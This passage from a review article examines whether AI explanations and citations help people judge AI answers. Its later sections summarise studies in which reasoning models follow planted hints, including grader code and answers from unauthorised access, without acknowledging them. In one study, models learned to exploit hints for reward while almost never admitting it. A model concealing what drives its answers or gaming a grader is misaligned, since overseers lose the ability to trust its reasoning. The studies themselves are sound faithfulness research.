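If, after reading the justifications, raters reach the correct verdict in 40%, 90%, 60% and 90% of cases in the four groups, the score is 0.70. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.50, because she judges only the right answers correctly. A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats her first verdicts also scores 0.50.

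Zhu and colleagues had found that justifications did not improve the judgements of 19 undergraduates. They then used the same study to check whether language models could stand in for people. When three models judged answers without justifications and without reasoning first, their average agreement with the students (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.065. Agreement rose to 0.481 when the models could reason first, and was 0.501 when they read a justification but did no reasoning.

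The researchers therefore let the models reason about bare answers but not about justified ones. This matches the students better, but a model may now change its verdict because it has stopped working out the problem itself, rather than because of the justification. Agreement with the students was also only moderate, and the students judged only mathematics, so the scores on factual questions depend entirely on models.

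With these judges, Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions. More accurate models did not score higher, and the most accurate were often among the lowest, mainly because the judges found wrong answers harder to catch when a stronger model had written the justification.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared versions of Tulu 3.1, a small open model, from before and after training on examples of preferred responses. When the earlier version wrote the justifications for school arithmetic problems, the judges caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, compared with 60.2% for the later version. The researchers suggest that this kind of training makes wrong justifications sound more convincing.

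That may be true, but stronger models also make different mistakes. If a model gets nearly all the easy questions right, its wrong answers will mostly be to hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot however the model justifies them. Sorting cases by the first verdict corrects for this only roughly, since it divides the wrong answers into two levels of difficulty. A clearer test would give raters the same wrong answers with justifications by different models.

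Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the justifications. Simpler language, a more formal style and numbered steps did not consistently help, and on school arithmetic all three lowered the scores of every model tested. On mathematics, scores rose by 0.024 to 0.083 when the justification mentioned any disagreement between the answer and the model's other attempts at the same problem. This method didn't work reliably on factual questions, for which a stronger model had to check the justifications.

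### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can help. Eighty students answered ten difficult LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong. All four groups of students saw the model's answers, and three also saw additional material.

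| Shown with the model's answer | Students' accuracy | Right model answers accepted | Wrong model answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The model's stated probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The model's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who read the model's explanations beat its accuracy of 60%. The other groups would have done better by copying all its answers. The students who read explanations accepted more of the right answers and also corrected more of the wrong ones, so a greater willingness to accept answers cannot explain the result. They corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers and therefore accepted at most 52.5%, so their $d'$ was at least 1.17. This is about twice the highest value from Palod and colleagues' data, though the tasks were different.

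However, these explanations were unusual because they covered all four options. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to explain each option in a sentence or two and describe how it related to the question, so readers could compare the case for the model's answer with what the model had written about the alternatives. A justification of the chosen answer alone might not have helped as much.

The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study. Those for correct options drew on a published preparation guide. Bansal's team wrote the explanations for wrong options themselves and matched the tone and length of the others. This matching may have removed clues to the errors.

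The statistics also warrant caution. Each group had only 20 students, and Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test result for accuracy as for correcting wrong answers, so one is probably a mistake. Even so, the difference in accuracy is large.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which the solver chooses the panel that completes a pattern in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing an AI system's answer, and after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either text or a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the system's output. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the answer, but did not rise further after they saw the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

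In a second experiment with 100 students, those working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles and those with an AI system's help solved 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw another model's probabilities accepted 75.8% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. The groups saw different puzzles, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

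Cohen and colleagues suggest that textual explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also text, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal account of a puzzle back into shapes. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse, since Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles and the researchers had to add the counts to the prompt. Both the task and the model changed between the studies, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

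### Doctors reading X-rays

The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) instead tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The system was right in 70% of cases. Participants saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map and 20 with both. The system wrote its explanations post hoc, after choosing the finding. Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was right and rated how much of each explanation was correct.

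Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the four conditions over all cases, but differences appeared when they separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the system was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the system was right but its explanation contained many errors, they were 6.6 points more accurate with written explanations than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. They agreed with the system in 67.3% of cases when they saw a written explanation alone and in an average of 63.8% otherwise. This looks much more like a greater readiness to accept suggestions than a better ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

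Participants also overrated the accuracy of the version with written explanations. They believed the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate. On average, participants also ranked written explanations highest of the four conditions, at 1.85, compared with 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for heat maps.

Adding a heat map to the text helped when right suggestions came with accurate explanations and wrong suggestions came with inaccurate ones. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, they were 3.9 points less accurate, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. A hospital could not count on a match, because nobody would know in advance which suggestions were wrong.

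### What readers could check for themselves

These experiments gave conflicting results on whether explanations help, but the results make more sense in light of what participants could check. Fok and Weld's argument implies that an explanation should help most when the reader can't easily judge the answer by itself but can judge the reasons for it. Palod and colleagues' data offer a rough test of this, because participants said how well they knew each problem before they saw R1's answer. The table shows how often they judged that answer correctly.

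| What participants said about the problem | Answer alone | One-sided explanation | Summary | Chain of thought | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| They might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| They could not solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without an explanation. With one, those who might have solved the problem given more time gained up to 16.6 points, and those who could not solve it gained up to 12.2. Some of these subgroups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the general pattern is what Fok and Weld would expect.

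It also fits the other studies. The students in Zhu and colleagues' study had passed a mathematics test and could judge most answers by working out the problem, so justifications added little. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly lacked the knowledge to judge either the answers or the reasons. When they overruled a model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. LSAT questions fall between these extremes because they are hard to solve but contain all the information a reader needs to test an explanation.

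Explanations can fail to help even when readers have everything they need to check them, as with the visual puzzles. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from written explanations on LSAT questions either, and the expert explanations from their study helped Cohen and colleagues' students much less than ChatGPT-5's did. So for an explanation to help, the reader must be able to check it with reasonable effort, and it must contain something that would look different if the answer were wrong.

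The X-ray study shows how an explanation can fail this last condition even when it is true. When the system's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was mostly correct, participants agreed with the suggestion 10.1 points more often than with no explanation. Suppose an explanation describes a cloudy area at the base of the left lung as a sign of pneumonia. A doctor can confirm on the image that the cloudy area is there, and so trace the answer to its evidence. But a partly collapsed lung can look much the same, and to choose between the two she needs to know which features of the image favour one over the other. An explanation that covered both possibilities might mention those features, as ChatGPT-5's explanations did for the options in each LSAT question, but one written only to support pneumonia could leave them out.

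## Experiments that add sources to explanations

The doctors in the X-ray study could compare each explanation with the X-ray, but someone who asks a chatbot a factual question often has nothing to compare the reply with. If the chatbot says that most South Americans live in Brazil and gives population figures as the reason, both the answer and the figures come from the model, and both may be wrong. A citation adds a source outside the model that the user can open, such as a table of national populations, to trace the answer to its evidence.

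A link to a source helps readers check an AI's answer only if they open it. If they don't, the link may just make the answer look well supported. Experiments on citations therefore need to measure both what people decide and whether they open the sources.

### Links beside an answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while answering three questions: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one on mathematics. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13. Participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of the cases where it was right and 9 of the cases where it was wrong. They then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that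 it was wrong. Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until opening the sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

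Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 adults in the United States. For each of eight factual questions with two possible answers, participants read a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta and then gave their own answer. The reply included an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to justify.

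The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, give discrimination ($d'$) and readiness to accept ($c$, where a lower value means more accepting).

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
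| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without sources, $d'$ is negative because participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible.

Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers, lowering $c$ by about 0.25 whether or not there were sources. Sources mostly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising $d'$ by 0.49 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one. Even with sources, people could barely tell which of Theta's answers were right.

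Whether to show sources alone or add an explanation depends on how often the model is right. People rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but accepted the most right answers when they saw both sources and an explanation. On these figures, showing both leads to more correct decisions once the model is right more than about 57% of the time. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would decide correctly in 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

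Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well the reply justified its answer. When they saw only an explanation, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When they also saw sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44. So the ratings gave some indication of whether the answer was right, but only when participants had sources.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the text gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so a rough division would have exposed the error. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three questions,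 so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for every reply that had any. Overall, participants opened a source for 25.8% of the replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. But more careful people may have opened more sources, and they might have done better anyway.

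People who opened a source still accepted a wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have missed the relevant fact on the page or given up looking for it.

### Evidence one click away

Readers who follow a link have to leave the reply and search a web page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made this much easier in *Show me the evidence*. They recruited 208 people online to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Participants saw the claim, the system's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the two documents the system had used. They then had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

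One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's certainty. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. For example, with 31% certainty, the system rejected a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict quoted a passage stating that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the certainty listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim. Some participants found the explanations of certainty confusing.

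| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

Explanation type had no significant effect on how often people used the system's verdicts. A separate test for wrong verdicts, reported in the version of the study in Sun's thesis, also found no significant difference ($p=0.307$). Discrimination was almost identical in the three groups, with $d'$ between 0.98 and 1.03. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have the evidence.

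That is compatible with the data, but so is a modest increase in over-reliance. People who read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4.0 percentage points more often than people without explanations. Even if every judgement were independent, the true difference could plausibly range from −4 to +12 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with them. The two studies' findings on the effect of explanations may therefore be consistent.

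They do differ in how much people over-relied overall. Participants used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts in the fact-checking study, but accepted between 68% and 83% of Theta's wrong answers. Several differences in design could explain this:

- Participants who doubted a verdict could choose to do more research. Those who doubted Theta had to commit to the opposite answer.
- Kim and colleagues chose questions on which most people's own guesses were wrong.
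- The fact-checking study took participants an average of 30 minutes, and the other study a median of 15, although both had eight items.
- The documents were on the same screen as the verdict, and the explanations quoted them, so participants knew what to look for.

The last difference is the most relevant to traceability, but the study can't isolate its effect because every participant had access to the documents. A comparison group without them would have shown how much the evidence reduced over-reliance.

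About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported relying on the evidence for 67.8% of their decisions and on the explanation for 51.8%. Warren and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may also have seemed more important to participants than answering trivia, but they note that people opened sources only about 7% of the time in an earlier experiment on health questions.

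Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking, since far fewer people opened every document when they were given an explanation. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also opened sources slightly less often when they had an explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. Reading fewer documents did not noticeably harm people's judgement in the fact-checking study, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. An explanation that quoted selectively could do more harm, because people who read only the explanation would not see what it had left out.

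People also used the system's verdicts more often when its certainty was high (62.6%) than when it was low (46.5%). This preference could not have helped them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong at each level of certainty.

Readers who find a passage also need to judge whether to believe it. Warren and colleagues withheld the publishers' names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for other signs of quality, such as statistics, which don't guarantee that a passage is correct.

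These rates of opening sources all come from studies and depend heavily on the setting. Kim and colleagues' participants checked sources in 63.8% of the cases that included them when a researcher was watching on a video call, but in only 25.8% when they worked alone online. Neither figure is a good estimate for people using a chatbot at home or at work.

### Matching individual claims to passages

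A reader who opens a citation may still have to search a long paper for the relevant passage, and the citation won't show her what the answer left out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for researchers that is meant to solve both problems.

Before anyone asks a question, the system divides a set of papers into claims and finds sentences in the papers that support each one. When a chatbot answers a question about the papers, a language model splits the answer into claims and matches them to the papers' claims. The user can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim from a paper and its supporting passages. A side panel lists the papers' relevant claims, coloring them teal if the answer included them and red if it omitted them, and a bar shows the share included.

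The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Participants had to improve two AI-written drafts of about 300 words each, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and one defending a paper against critics. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface also let them click on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source text. The study therefore compares detailed sourcing with ordinary sourcing and can't show the effect of having sources at all.

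PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the chatbot's model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged. If $x$ is the original draft, $y$ the edited one and $L(x,y)$ the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, then

$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{L(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

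where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the drafts in words, not counting common words such as "the". Replacing 60 words in a draft of 300 gives a score of 0.80. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, which is not a significant difference.

The researchers call this a gap between trust and behaviour, because participants became more sceptical but kept relying on the AI's text. However, the score depends on how many words participants changed, not how many errors they corrected. Someone who fixes the only wrong number in a 300-word draft scores above 0.99, and someone who checks every sentence and finds nothing wrong scores 1. One participant reported making no edits but asking the chatbot questions to check its accuracy, which counts as complete reliance under this score.

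The study also cannot show whether people were right to trust the model less, because it did not measure whether they found more errors, and PaperTrail's own matches may have been wrong. In an offline test, the system recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts. This test measured how well it extracted claims, but not how well it matched them to an answer.

Participants had practical reasons not to check more. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and PaperTrail took 90 seconds on average to answer a question. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote that it had made them depend on the AI more. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler interface, and one complained that it was too cluttered for a small laptop screen. They clicked on sources and claims more often with PaperTrail (12.5 times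 on average, compared with 8.3), but individuals varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The extra clicks may also reflect confusion rather than careful checking.

### Existence, support and use

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, it doesn't support the claim, or the model didn't use it to produce the answer. A reader can check for the first two problems by trying to open and read the source, but she can't find out that way whether the model used it.

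Early chatbots were well known for inventing references. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 case study in which ChatGPT made up sources on medical topics. Systems that search the web and link to the pages they find should do this less. When Kim and colleagues collected links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the summer of 2024, all the linked pages were real.

To measure support, researchers typically check an answer statement by statement. They calculate how much of the answer its citations support (coverage, or recall) and how many of the citations do their job (precision):

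$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{statements that their citations support}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

If an answer makes ten statements, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their statements, coverage is 0.60 and precision is 0.75. A system could raise its precision by citing sources only for the safest statements, but its coverage would fall. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu and colleagues, who found that popular AI search engines frequently made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations. Those search engines have changed a great deal since then, so the failure rates from 2023 should not be used to estimate current ones.

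A citation can help readers who open it even if it does not support the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, accurate sources accompanied wrong answers, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But participants who did not open the links saw only a wrong answer with reputable web addresses listed below it.

Whether a model used a source depends on how it computed its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) deals with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The paper distinguishes correct citations, whose sources support the statement, from faithful ones, which require at least a causal link between the cited text and the answer. For example, a model may have learned in training that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.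 If it answers from memory and cites an encyclopaedia article that gives the same date, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the article did not produce the answer.

Users may easily assume that an answer's information came from the sources it cites, as one participant in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study did with ChatGPT. In the controlled experiment that followed, ChatGPT's explanations did not come from the cited sources. The researchers added three links chosen at random from those that Perplexity had returned. The sources still improved people's judgement, which fits Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision.

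Faithfulness matters more when someone relies on the system repeatedly. Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about refunds and cites the company's refund policy. If it answers from memory, its citations will be correct until the company changes the policy, and then it may keep giving the old answer with a link to the new page. The company could check in advance whether the chatbot uses the page by giving it a version with a different refund period, as in the test with the shop sign.

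## Tests that change the input and read the explanation

To test whether a chatbot's explanations are accurate about what affects its answers, researchers change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. A company that tests its chatbot with a changed refund page and looks only at the answers learns whether the page affects them, but not whether the explanations are accurate about its effect.

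Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a shop and asks whether it is open, and the model answers yes. She asks again in a new conversation and adds, "My neighbour says it's closed." This time the model answers, "No, the lights at the back are off." Only the neighbour's remark differs between the two requests, so unless the answer changed by chance, the remark changed it. The explanation doesn't mention the remark, so even if the lights really are off, she doesn't learn from it why the answer changed.

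### Counting only the answers that moved

Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write a long chain of thought before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with various hints at a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Five kinds of hint were added text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

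| | Runs |
|---|---|
| All runs with a text hint (498 questions × 5 hints × 12 models) | 29,880 |
| The answer moved to the hinted option | 10,276 |
| The answer moved and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint | 7,161 |

The mention rate is the share of moved answers for which the model acknowledged the hint:

$$\text{mention rate}=\frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276}=69.7\%$$

In the other 19,604 runs, the model kept its answer or switched to an option that the hint did not suggest. If the professor's hint did not influence the answer, the explanation does not need to mention it. Dividing by all 29,880 runs would lower the rate to 24.0% and make the explanations look much worse. However, each model answered each question only once without a hint, so a few of the 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option might have changed without it.

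### Biased prompts and inserted words

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompts of models that are now obsolete, for instance by placing the correct options in worked examples according to a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

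*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested small models trained to give an answer and an explanation. The researchers inserted a word or two into the input and checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and the model has to say whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from this, contradicts it or does neither. It answered "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", it answered "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the word "blue".

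The table gives the range over four versions of the model.

| Task | Answer changed | Inserted words unmentioned, share of changed answers | Inserted words unmentioned, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Everyday knowledge | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which sentence defies common sense | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Atanasova and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure how often an ordinary explanation was unfaithful. For each question, they tried 16 insertions of random words and 16 insertions chosen by a second model, which they had trained to find influential ones. A question counted against the tested model if any of these insertions changed the answer without appearing in the explanation.

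They also tested whether the reasons in an explanation were enough to produce the answer. One model judged that people talking outside a building may or may not be having a chat before going in, and explained that "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers then gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it answered that the second follows from the first. On the common-sense task, where the explanation replaced the sensible sentence, the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases. Unlike a search for missing words, this test can catch explanations that contain a reason the model doesn't use.

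### Comparing mentions with influence

A model can get a perfect score on the inserted-word test by copying the whole question into its explanation. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that an explanation is informative only if it mentions influential factors more often than factors that made little difference.

They also object to counting only the answers that change. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may flip the model's choice between two options, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not, although it had far more influence. They measure influence by the total shift in probability over all the possible answers. If $P(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before the insertion and $Q(y)$ the probability after it, the shift is

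$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

For example, if inserting a word lowers the probability of "neither" from 0.8 to 0.1, raises that of "contradicts" from 0.1 to 0.8, and leaves that of "follows" at 0.1, the shift is $(0+0.7+0.7)/2=0.7$. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is 0 if mentions are unrelated to the size of the shift, and higher if the explanations tend to mention the words that cause larger shifts.

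The two methods gave conflicting results for Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, when it answered first and explained afterwards. When the inserted word changed the answer, the explanations left it out less often on everyday-knowledge questions (24.1%) than on pairs of sentences (29.3%). But the correlation was much lower for everyday-knowledge questions (0.083) than for pairs of sentences (0.411). The everyday-knowledge explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they included the inserted word whether or not it had affected the answer.

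A simpler version of the score, from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), records only whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. Every insertion then falls into one of four groups, shown here with invented counts:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | $a=70$ | $b=30$ |
| Answer stayed the same | $c=60$ | $d=140$ |

The correlation is

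$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}\approx 0.38$$

The mention rate here is 70%. It would still be 70% if $c$ were 140 and $d$ were 60, but $\phi$ would drop to 0, because the explanations would mention 70% of the inserted words whatever their effect.

Researchers can also use this comparison to train a model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two models with about 8 billion parameters for mentioning an insertion if it had changed their answer and leaving it out otherwise. In one example, they inserted "secretly" into a story about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's answer changes to say that Jordan wants to take the credit, its explanation should cite the secrecy as a reason. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on tasks not used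 in training. But training on random words carried over only weakly to opinions attributed to a user, and only in one of the two models. Training on opinions did not carry over to random words. A good score on one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations will mention other kinds.

### Hints given to reasoning models

In 2025, researchers began to ask whether models trained to reason at length are more likely to describe what influences their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek R1 described the influence of a cue in its prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

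Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic were less encouraging in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published a few months later. As Young describes the study, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA:

- an expert's opinion
- the model's own supposed earlier answer
- a visual pattern that marks one option
- metadata that seems to contain the answer
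- the code of a program that will grade the answer
- an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access

When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a separate experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score but acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

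Young's 12 models included R1 and several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Their mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. Models acknowledged a hint from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time and one about the grading system 77.7%, but the professor's opinion only 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. Ordinary users are much more likely to mention an opinion or an earlier answer than to paste in answers obtained through unauthorised access.

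*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including newer closed ones. The models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of runs, with rates of 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages cover all runs, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so they are not comparable with the rates above.

DeepSeek R1 appears in all four studies, and its results show how much the method matters.

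| Study | R1's mention rate | Runs counted | How the researchers identified a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | 32.3% | All | Keywords |
| Anthropic's study | 39% | Answer moved | Language-model judge |
| Chua and Evans | 59% | Answer moved | Language-model judge |
| Young | 74.8% | Answer moved | Language-model judge |
| Young, second method | 94.8% | Answer moved | Keywords, then three judges for unclear cases |

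Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made models more likely to discuss them, and the version of R1 may also have changed. But the last two rows describe the same answers. Over all 12 models, the keyword method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the answers changed by the professor's hint. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that hint, and found that it did in 53.9% of them.

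An explanation can mention the professor without disclosing his influence, for example by stating that the model reached the same answer independently. The word "professor" in the text therefore does not show that the explanation describes how the model used the hint. Even an explanation that attributes the answer to the professor could be wrong about how much he influenced it.

Users may see the hint acknowledged less often than these rates suggest, because they usually read the final answer instead of the chain of thought. When Young searched each part for keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the models may be leaving it out along with most of their other reasoning,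 since a final answer can be very short.

Mehta also concludes that models deliberately conceal hints, because they confirmed noticing the hint 99.4% of the time when asked afterwards. But the question was still in the conversation, so a model could have reread it and found the hint then. The 99.4% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own count of 317 runs in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it and then gave a negative reply to the follow-up. The reported confirmation rates allow for only about 30 denials of noticing the hint. In the other runs, the models may have denied being influenced by it, since the follow-up asked about that too.

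Mehta also found that asking models to look for hints isn't a reliable remedy. In the main experiment, models given this instruction appeared to report every hint, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The keyword search may account for some of these reports, because it would count "I see no hints" as a report of a hint. In another experiment, accuracy was 27.7% with the instruction and 43.6% without it, and models chose the hinted wrong answer 53.2% of the time with the instruction and 29.5% without it. These differences may partly reflect different questions, because the study did not match them across conditions.

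None of these studies tests a flagship model released after early 2026. The newest closed models they test are from late 2025, and the developers have since released others. Outsiders can't run the full test on most closed models because they see at most a summary of the chain of thought.

### Influences that nobody planted

Planted hints such as a stolen answer key are rare in real questions, and models may recognise them as tests. In one of Mehta's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified, and later suggested that the tag might have been a test of whether it would follow misleading information. Planted hints also usually point to wrong answers, which gives a model something to comment on. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones.

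*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. For each task, a language model read 30 of the applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the decision. The researchers then produced two versions of many applications, meant to differ only in one of these characteristics, and compared the decisions.

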